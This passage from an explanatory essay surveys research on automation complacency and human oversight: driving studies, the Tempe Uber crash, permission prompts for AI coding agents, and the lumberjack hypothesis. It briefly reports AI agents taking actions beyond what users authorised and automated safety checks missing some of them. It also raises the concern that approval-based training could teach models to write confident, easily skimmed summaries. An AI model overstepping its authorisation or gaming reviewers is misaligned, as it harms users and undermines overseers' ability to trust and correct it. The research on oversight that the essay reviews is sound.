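To show that people are complacent, researchers would need to work out in advance how often people should check the machine, based on its failure rate and the downsides of checking and of missing a failure. They would then have to record where people look and show that they check less often than that. Participants would also need enough experience or information to know roughly how often the machine fails. With eye tracking, researchers can also identify people who look straight at a failure but don't take it in, which is a different problem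 from not checking.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best pattern of looking for a flight simulation with one automated task, and finds that this pattern is the same however reliable the automation is. When the paper applied the model to existing data, people with constant, highly reliable automation used their attention less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which is inconsistent with complacency, according to the paper.

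The improvement counts against the idea that people grow steadily more careless, but they could have improved and still checked too little throughout. Complacency therefore remains a plausible explanation of the 1993 results, though the results don't prove it.

### Why a takeover takes time

Someone who notices a failure immediately may still not be ready to deal with it. Bainbridge's plant operators arrived up to half an hour before taking control because they needed that time to build up a picture of the process. The picture consisted more of predictions and decisions that would be useful later than of raw readings. For example, an operator might have worked out that the temperature would peak in ten minutes and planned to reduce the heating just before then.

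An operator taking over can read the temperature in a second, but needs longer to see where it is heading and what has already been done about it. Bainbridge's half-hour figure reflects what operators chose to do in plants where conditions change slowly, so it doesn't show how long a takeover must take. A driver may need only seconds to take over, and may have no more time than that.

Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this delay in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants performed a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. The experiment compared five levels of control, from working without the system to leaving every decision to it. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

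People who had lost situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed, and how much awareness they kept depended on how much control they had. Under full automation, participants still noticed the basic facts but understood less well what they meant. Endsley and Kiris think this was most likely because people had become passive, taking in the system's conclusions instead of working things out.

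This result is useful because skill decay can't easily explain it. People don't go out of practice during one short experiment. It also shows that someone monitoring a system can pass a test of whether they saw something and still be out of the loop. However, the measured harm was slower decisions, and how much a delay matters depends on the task.

Handing over decisions doesn't always reduce awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people controlled a changing simulated process with different parts of the work automated. They had higher situation awareness when the computer chose between options, but recovered less well from failures when it carried out the actions. The two experiments used different tasks, and together they suggest that awareness depends on which part of the work people keep.

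### Drivers who supervise their cars

Studies of drivers who supervise partially automated cars have produced conflicting results. Some found that supervising lowered mental workload, some found that it raised it, and others found no difference. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants:

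| | Change with partial automation, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Side tasks, all studies | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |
| Side tasks, simulators only | 0.76 more | 0.48 to 1.03 more |
| Side tasks, real roads only | 0.11 more | 0.07 less to 0.29 more |

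The finding that drivers look away more is the strongest. It shows no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results over dull ones. It also held when Vasta and Biondi excluded glances at the instrument panel, which a supervising driver has good reason to check.

The evidence on side tasks, such as using a phone, is much less certain. The large effect in simulators comes from only three groups of drivers, and a simulated crash can't kill anyone. On real roads, the difference could be due to chance. The results for side tasks also showed signs of publication bias.

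Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers get bored and look around to raise their workload to a comfortable level. This seems to conflict with the finding that workload didn't fall. Both could be true if looking around made up for the easier driving, but supervising a car may also be about as demanding as driving it, as the factory-inspection experiment would suggest. The measures are also ambiguous, because most behavioural studies timed how quickly drivers responded to a test signal, and a slow response can mean that a driver is too busy or not alert enough.

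*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), an older review that includes more advanced systems, reports that drivers rated their workload at 43.5% of the maximum when driving manually and 22.7% when the car controlled both steering and speed. They also completed about 2.6 times as many tasks on an in-car screen when the car was in control as when they drove manually.

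The effect on situation awareness depended on what drivers were doing. Drivers who had a reason or an instruction to look for objects around them could be more aware than manual drivers, while those who did other tasks were less aware. This suggests that automation frees attention that drivers can give to the road or to something else. Still, an instruction to watch the road may work in an experiment but wear off during a daily commute. Mackworth's participants got worse at detecting signals over time even though they had clear instructions.

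### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

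The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching between labels such as "vehicle" and "other", and couldn't predict her path. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. At the road's speed limit of 45 miles an hour, a car travels about 370 feet in 5.6 seconds and 80 feet in 1.2 seconds. An operator watching the road might have had time to act, but one who waited for the system to recognise the danger would have had almost none.

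Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB as saying that the operator had been looking for an extended period towards the bottom of the centre console, where there was a phone. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the distracted operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency.

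A vigilance decrement is an unlikely explanation, because the operator had been driving for only about 19 minutes and was looking elsewhere. Complacency fits better. Moray and Inagaki's objection is weak here, since an experimental car on a public road can kill someone within seconds of a mistake, and nobody weighing that risk sensibly would take long looks at a phone. But the video can't show why the operator looked away, because someone who trusted the car would look the same as someone who knew the risk and ignored it.

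The operator's inattention was also not the only factor in the crash. According to Fortune (2019), the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Streetsblog reports that Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking and, five months before the crash, had cut the number of test drivers in each car from two to one. A second person might have noticed Herzberg or seen that the driver wasn't looking. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, without the operator's help.

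## Whether frequent approval requests keep people attentive

If people lose skill and attention because they rarely have to intervene, frequent approval requests might preserve both. The boredom theory predicts this, since every request gives the person something to do. A request is also harder to miss than a skipping pointer on a clock, because the machine stops until the person answers.

AI coding agents that ask permission before acting are a good test of whether frequent requests keep people attentive. Developers may face dozens or hundreds of these requests a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After studying how people respond to them, the company changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Instead of asking permission by default, these sessions start in "auto mode", in which a separate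 AI check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automatic check.

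Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the check blocked 89%. The published totals allow a full breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to the check. They refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. People might read more carefully if they saw only the few requests that a check flagged as uncertain, but the study didn't test that.

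A check can also catch more dangerous actions by blocking more actions of every kind, so the false alarm rate matters. Anthropic gives no such rate for this study, but in an earlier test on its employees' work, it found that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster, so those who reached 50 prompts may have included more of the careless ones.

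The testers' poor performance at the start matters more than their later decline. In the vigilance experiments, watchers detected about 70% to 85% of signals at first. These testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in the session, when they had seen few prompts, and 13.6% overall. Tiredness during the session can therefore explain only a small part of this result, even though the problem is usually called approval fatigue. Testers may have arrived with a habit of approving, or may never have understood the commands well enough to refuse them.

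They also had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs. A tester who assumed that commands couldn't do real damage in a test environment might reasonably have approved almost anything. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and three said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment. The 13.6% is therefore probably too low for people working on their own projects. But even at three times that rate, people would approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

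Anthropic was also testing its own product, and the check may have had an advantage if it was designed to block the kinds of commands that were planted. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the results, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. He adds that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

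### Would people judge better if they were asked less?

Anthropic's study compares people with software, so it provides little evidence about how the number of requests affects people's judgement. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is more relevant. In its experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

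| How the assistant got permission | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18 | 60% |
| A model approved some actions and asked about the rest | 10 | 54% |
| The participant set rules in advance, and could choose "ask" | 10.9 | 40% |

People who saw fewer prompts did not judge them better. One group saw 10 prompts, seven of them for unrequested actions, and approved 46% of those seven. People who saw all 18 prompts approved 40% of the same actions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who set their own rules blocked clearly less than those who were asked to approve every action. They mostly set the rule to "ask", then said yes when the assistant asked.

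All three groups still did far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, although these participants had nothing real at stake either. One likely reason is that the prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount of money and recipient involved. The sessions were also short, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants were often reminded that the assistant could overstep. The two studies also measured different things. For example, 88% of those asked to approve every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would be happy with.

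In real coding work, few requests deserve a refusal. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of them, and an automatic reviewer refused seven of those. If it judged them correctly, a user would read about 100 harmless requests for each one worth refusing. The skips on Mackworth's clock were about as rare. A person answering permission prompts is therefore busy, but still has to spot a rare signal among many ordinary events, and gets far more practice at approving requests than at refusing them.

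### What people can judge from a prompt

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The figure alone is weak evidence, because someone who judged every Codex request perfectly might approve 99%. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which is more informative because it shows that they don't simply agree to everything. But people can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger.

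A plan also gives people more to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains, so someone could read the prompt carefully and still not know whether running the file was safe. The paper links 105 of the 290 reports it examined to problems with user review. In 31 of these, the prompt didn't make the effects clear. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

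Frequent prompts can reduce oversight because people turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of working faster.

Salerno and colleagues also surveyed practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Focusing on these requests is sensible, but it works only if people recognise a risky request at first glance, which Anthropic's testers may have failed to do.

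People who review code carefully can still skim approval prompts. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which is not a meaningful difference. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%). Heavy users may hear about more problems and also face more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. Warning people about the risks is therefore unlikely to be enough to make them review actions closely.

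### What experienced users do instead

People who use an agent a lot tend to change how they supervise it. In the February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. This rose to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

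Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead watch for moments when the agent needs them. This is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may occur because people who have turned prompts off can no longer object by refusing one and have to interrupt instead. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

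Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help (7%). A higher interruption rate is therefore only a rough sign of closer supervision.

Wu and colleagues tested whether developers who give their agents more freedom compensate in other ways. They found no sign that these developers used more safeguards, and often they looked less closely at the actions they approved. The survey doesn't rule out that they interrupted more. Overall, developers stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky command.

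Within Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People clearly didn't need to intervene as often to get good results. But a better agent would cause both changes even if its users had become worse at noticing failures. The figures therefore support the view that routine performance improved, but they provide little evidence about how well people handle failures.

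*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed finished AI-written changes to public software projects. They approved 30.1% of these changes in the first half of their review periods and 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

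Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, in which reviewers grew used to the code and stopped looking as hard. They argue that reviewers whose trust was justified would approve more but keep inspecting just as closely. This seems wrong, because a good reason to trust the code is also a good reason to spend less time checking it, and better code gives reviewers less to comment on. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the code improved, so their results could be due to either justified trust or habituation.

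### Removing the prompts or redesigning them

Anthropic concludes that most approval prompts should be removed. Besides the experiment, it examined sessions that its safety system had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result is encouraging because it comes from real work. But users chose which mode to use, and an AI model graded the harm. The auto mode rate would also be misleadingly low if harmless sessions were more likely to be flagged in that mode.

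OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with automatic review. They cite fatigue and lack of expertise as reasons people approve commands they don't fully understand. The two companies' agreement is some evidence, but both sell agents that are more useful if customers can leave them running.

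The case for removing prompts depends on how carefully people would otherwise review each action. In its earlier post on auto mode, Anthropic says the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. It concedes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

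Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame careless approvals on how companies design and deploy agents. Users have to do their own work while supervising an agent that produces plans, commands and results faster than they can read them. Current interfaces do little to help users understand this output, so asking for their approval doesn't give them the means to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals could make agents worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success when they train a model, the model could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

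They propose several ways to support judgement:

- Deliberate friction, such as asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to say what evidence would change their mind.
- Reviewing a finished unit of work all at once, so that people can judge related actions together.
- Planting known errors to find out whether reviewers still notice them, with a break or retraining for those who don't.
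- Rotating people between tasks, or between work with and without AI, and having them regularly practise without it.

These proposals draw on research into automation and human–computer interaction, but the paper doesn't test them on people supervising agents. It acknowledges that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. It also claims that supervising an agent weakens the abilities needed to supervise it. The evidence we have seen doesn't fully support this claim, because most studies of deskilling can't separate lost skill from reduced effort. The Japanese colonoscopy study gives some support to rotation, because doctors who worked both with and without AI maintained their unassisted performance.

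Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Judging by the February figures, people do adapt, but in ways that are convenient for them, which may or may not make them better supervisors.

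The two sides partly agree about prompts. If a question takes 30 seconds to answer, asking it at each of 100 prompts a day would take 50 minutes, while asking it at five would take two and a half. Such friction is therefore practical only if there are few prompts, and Mitchell and colleagues also want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. The two sides disagree about what happens once the routine prompts are gone. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without having to approve every action. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will stay able to do so unless the system's design and their employers help them.

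### How often people act and how well they judge

We can measure how much judgement a person's interventions involve by comparing how often they refuse safe and dangerous requests, not by counting the interventions. Someone who refuses 3% of each is contributing no judgement, even if they answer 200 prompts a day.

The measure d′, which we used for people watching for rare signals, can also be applied to the testers' answers. Anthropic doesn't report how often its testers refused ordinary prompts. If they refused 3%, as users do in practice, their d′ would be about 0.8, compared with 2.7 for the invented watcher in the earlier example at the start of the watch. A d′ of 0.8 would mean that the testers' answers reflected only a little judgement.

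Asking people for approval less often can help if it improves their judgement enough to make up for the dangerous requests they no longer see. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous. At the testers' rate, a person stops 1.4 of them on average. If software instead approves the 900 requests that look safest, including two dangerous ones by mistake, the person sees the other 100, eight of which are dangerous. They then have to recognise only about 17% of those eight to do as well as before. If they recognised 60%, they would stop nearly five.

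With fewer prompts, the person would also have more time for each one. Spending three seconds on each of 1,000 prompts takes 50 minutes, enough for 30 seconds on each of 100. But people may not use the extra time, and Yan's participants judged no better when they had fewer prompts. Extra time also doesn't help if the prompt shows only a file name.

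## Whether rarer failures make up for worse responses

Better automation can leave people worse at handling its failures and still reduce harm, because they have fewer failures to handle. To weigh these two effects, we can estimate the expected harm over a period such as a year:

expected harm = failures that need a person × chance of a bad response × cost of a bad response

Suppose a plant's control system has 20 failures a year that need a person, and operators respond badly to 5% of them. The plant has one bad outcome a year on average. An upgrade cuts the failures to four a year, but the operators are out of practice and respond badly to 30% of them. The average rises to 1.2 bad outcomes a year, even though failures are a fifth as common. If the operators responded badly to only 20%, the average would fall to 0.8.

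### The break-even point

If a bad outcome costs the same before and after the upgrade, expected harm falls only if

new chance of a bad response / old chance < old number of failures / new number

In the example, failures became five times rarer, but the chance of a bad response rose sixfold, from 5% to 30%, so the upgrade did more harm than good. The two effects would have cancelled out if the chance had risen only to 25%.

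Part of such a rise may occur without any loss of skill or attention. Suppose 16 of the original 20 failures were easy, with a 1% chance of a bad response, and four were hard, with a 21% chance. The average was then 5%. If the upgrade eliminates the easy failures and the operators stay as good as they were, they will respond badly to 21% of the remaining failures. Their rate of bad responses is about four times as high, but the plant has only 0.84 bad outcomes a year instead of 1.0. Harm increases only if their chance of responding badly to a hard failure rises above 25%. A company that compared its operators' average record before and after such an upgrade would therefore exaggerate any loss of skill or attention.

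The remaining failures may also be more serious. If each bad outcome does twice as much harm after the upgrade, the break-even chance halves to 12.5%. The clogged cooling pipe could become more serious in this way, because a controller that compensates until it reaches its limit hands over a worse problem than one that stops early. But an upgrade that mainly prevents the most dangerous failures can be worthwhile even if people handle the rest much worse.

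Finally, automation improves results while it works. An upgrade is worth having overall if

routine gain > new expected harm − old expected harm

The upgrade in the example adds 0.2 bad outcomes a year. If each costs $50,000, the added harm is $10,000 a year, which a small saving in fuel would cover. If each costs $50 million, the added harm is $10 million a year. The upgrade could therefore be sensible in a warehouse but reckless in a chemical plant. The comparison also requires putting a dollar value on injuries and deaths, and the people who benefit from everyday operation may not be the ones who get hurt.

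Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how an organisation could knowingly accept worse responses. In their mathematical model, staff and an automated checker both look for errors. As the checker improves, staff skill adds less while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill. In a numerical example, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors with the least informative checker and 99.3% with the most informative one, but with the most informative checker it stops routine practice altogether. When that checker first fails, the organisation catches only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% when the least informative one fails.

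By our calculation, even if detection stayed that low throughout every outage, the better checker would let fewer errors through unless it was out of action more than about 19% of the time. In the model, the gap in detection shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods as staff retrain, which strengthens the case for the better checker. But an organisation may care about its worst day as well as its average. Keeping staff skilled enough to catch at least half of the errors during any outage would add about 15% to its costs with the best checker. These numbers follow from assumptions that Gan and Gan chose, so they show that the trade-off is possible, but not how large it is in practice.

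### The lumberjack hypothesis

One hypothesis is that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but makes people perform worse when the automation fails. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues call this trade-off the "lumberjack" effect. *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) compares working automation to a standing tree and failed automation to a falling one.

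The hypothesis is about the chance of a bad response, which is only one part of expected harm. It can be true even of a system that makes failures so rare that total harm falls, and it doesn't require people to perform worse in every case.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the systems within each experiment by stage and authority, with manual work at the bottom. They then ranked the results, treating two conditions as tied unless their difference was statistically significant.

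For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. It is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they show no tendency to agree or disagree. For example, if the most automated of three systems gives the best performance and the other two are tied, tau is 0.82. These are the averages:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
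|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Failure performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The improvement in routine performance is the clearest result. Situation awareness and performance during failures both declined with more automation, but these results only narrowly reached statistical significance. Only five of the nine experiments on performance during failures found that it got worse. For situation awareness, five experiments found a decline, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

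The effect of automation on workload narrowly missed significance, with a reported p-value of 0.056. That value seems too low, since the published test statistic corresponds to about 0.11. The evidence that more automation makes work feel easier is therefore weaker than it looks. The driving studies also found almost no average change in mental workload.

### Is there a threshold?

Onnasch and colleagues suspected that people have much more trouble with failures once automation chooses actions, instead of only gathering and analysing information. If a medical program selects the treatment as well as giving the diagnosis, the doctor can stop thinking about which treatment to use, and may be unprepared to choose one when the program fails.

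Six experiments compared systems on either side of this line. In these experiments, the average correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for failure performance, both much stronger than in the full set.

The second figure comes from only two experiments, because the other four didn't measure failure performance. The same three researchers ran both. The researchers also looked for the threshold after seeing the data, along with several other possible influences, which makes a chance finding more likely. The threshold is still a reasonable guess, since people probably learn more about a situation when they have to decide what to do. But the evidence isn't strong enough to assume that automation below the threshold is safe.

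### What the correlations can't say about size

We can't put these correlations into the formula for expected harm, because tau doesn't measure how much worse people did. It depends on the order of the results and on whether the differences are significant, which depends partly on the size of the experiment. Suppose people respond badly to 5% of failures with one system and 6% with a more automated one. In a large enough experiment, that difference is significant and tau is −1, as it would be if the second figure were 50%. If the second figure were 15% in a small experiment, the difference might not be significant, and tau would then be 0.

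The figure for improvement (0.51) is larger than the figure for deterioration (0.34) because improvement was more consistent across experiments. This doesn't show that automation is worthwhile, because a more consistent effect isn't necessarily larger or more valuable, and a single disaster can outweigh a small gain that appears every time.

The experiments also don't show whether failures would become rarer. Researchers decide how many failures participants see, usually several within an hour or two, so that they have responses to measure. This is a sensible way to compare responses, but a designer also needs to know how often failures would happen, and that has to come from another source.

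### Professional crews in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Only one of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, measured failure performance, and it found no significant effect. The four experiments gave little support for the trade-off, but a single test of failure performance is also little evidence against it.

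In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported a test with eight licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator. A computer system helped the crews carry out procedures, and each crew used all four of its settings, from manual to highly automated. During a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system, one valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to block the flow. A later disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown brought the problem back.

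The crews handled the stuck valve about equally well at every setting, and their workload didn't change significantly. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the valve broke, but the system that helped with procedures never gave a wrong instruction or became unavailable. If a system that helps people manage faults keeps working, we should expect more automation to help them with a broken valve. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test whether routine gains came with worse responses to failure.

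Eight crews may also have been too few to detect a difference. Suppose the study had scored each response as good or bad, and the true chance of a bad response rose from 5% to 30%, as in our example. Even if no crew responded badly without the automated system, at least five of the eight would have to respond badly with it before we could confidently rule out chance. A 30% rate would produce five or more bad responses only about 6% of the time. The study used response times and graded scores, which are more sensitive, but this calculation shows that eight crews can miss a large effect.

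Wickens and colleagues also criticised the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. An operator could know that a valve was important without knowing whether it was open, so the reported rise in awareness may partly reflect general knowledge of the plant.

The operators reported more difficulty staying in the loop as automation increased, which supported the hypothesis. Wickens and colleagues argue that these reports deserved more weight. They are useful evidence that professionals notice a drawback, but professionals may also compensate for it. The operators may also have disliked a system that was new to them.

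### The rejoinder

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusion with data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, where they again found no effect on response time or task performance. They put the statistical power of this analysis at 94%, but statistical power depends on the size of the effect researchers want to detect. They also pointed out that the meta-analysis had accepted indirect measures of situation awareness, such as errors, and argued that it was therefore unfair to reject theirs as unconventional.

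The extra data make it less likely that the first analysis missed a large effect by chance. The objection that the procedure system kept working still stands, because more examples of the same kind of failure can't show how crews would respond to a different kind.

An earlier experiment gives some evidence on routine performance. In slides titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning describe a 2002 test in another nuclear simulator. Participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures, and automation had no significant effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. However, most participants were engineers instead of licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the procedure system. People who can ignore a system may keep doing the work themselves and so avoid the effects the experiment was meant to detect.

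The same slides describe a 2009 study in which automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers found 17 cases in which operators had probably fallen out of the loop. After experts examined these cases, the researchers concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. The study was exploratory and varied several other things at once, so it is suggestive at best, but it weakens the claim that highly automated control always puts trained operators out of the loop.

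### What counts as an automation failure

The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by "automation failure". Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that a definition covering only malfunctions of the automation itself excludes events that matter in real work. A definition that covers every unexpected outcome is too broad, because researchers can no longer agree on what they are testing.

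They proposed three main categories:

- In an elementary failure, part of the automation stops working, for example because it loses power or its program contains an error.
- In a systemic failure, the automation depends on something that lets it down, such as a sensor that feeds it false readings, or it operates in conditions it wasn't designed for.
- In an interaction breakdown, people can't tell what the automation is doing or what it can do, for example because it has a hidden mode.

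The categories overlap. In the Asiana crash, the automatic throttle worked as designed, but the crew didn't realise that it had stopped controlling the speed. That could count as an interaction breakdown or as automation working outside the conditions it was designed for. On the narrow definition, it wouldn't be an automation failure.

The stuck valve is another borderline case. It left the plant in a state where the procedure system couldn't continue to the next step. The software hadn't malfunctioned, but the crew had to solve a problem that it couldn't. Even critics could find this relevant to the broad question of how people respond when automation can't help, but it is much less relevant to whether people notice when automation misleads them.

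The boundary between routine and failure performance was unclear to the researchers too. Jamieson and Skraaning listed the experiment's result for task performance as routine performance in their 2018 table, but treated it as failure performance in the 2020 paper.

Several commentaries propose other ways to divide the subject. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, proposes studying failures in the whole system of people and machines. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offer a complementary classification based on how people use skills, rules and knowledge. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that researchers should focus on how displays show what the automation is doing, because automation can work as designed and still contribute to an accident.

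Expected harm should be calculated from the broad count, which includes every time a person has to step in, whether or not an engineer would say that the software failed. Suppose that after an upgrade, a company's log shows four malfunctions a year but omits six cases in which the software worked as designed and a person still had to step in. People then intervene ten times a year. If the old system caused 1.0 bad outcome a year, the break-even chance of a bad response is 10%, not the 25% calculated from the logged malfunctions alone.

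We need the finer categories of failure to predict how people respond. A system that stops and displays a warning prompts its operator to act, while one that continues with false readings may give no sign of trouble. Averaging the two kinds of failure could hide a large effect of automation on one of them.

### Newer tests

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested the threshold more directly. They had 204 students manage simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided whether the aircraft would come too close. For the others, the software found such conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

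Students with the highlighting software resolved the missed conflicts faster. This supports the lumberjack hypothesis with a far larger sample than the nuclear study had. It also fits the proposed threshold, because one system supported analysis while the other took action. But the participants were again students, and software that misses a fifth of all conflicts is much less reliable than anything a real control centre would use. A slower response also isn't necessarily bad if the aircraft stay far enough apart.

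Griffiths and colleagues found that students resolved fewer missed conflicts after their fatigue or workload had risen above their own average, but more after their trust in the automation had risen. In an earlier experiment by the same group, responses slowed as trust rose. Complacency may therefore explain some poor responses, but rising trust doesn't reliably predict that someone will handle the next failure badly.

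A second air traffic study, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), examined systems that both highlighted aircraft and resolved conflicts. Its results suggest that highlighting can help people catch a conflict that the resolver misses, as long as the highlighting still works. If both fail on the same conflict, people do worse, apparently because they rely on the highlights to show them where to look. A simpler backup is therefore less useful if it fails at the same time as the main system, as would often happen if both used the same faulty sensor.

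It is still unclear whether these results apply to AI chatbots and similar tools. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, notes that the lumberjack effect was established only in trained operators working in bounded domains. Most of them were students who had learned a laboratory task in a few hours, which is very different from a pilot's training. But they had a defined task and could see when the automation failed, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for advice on an unfamiliar subject may never find out that the answer was wrong.

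### What this means for real work

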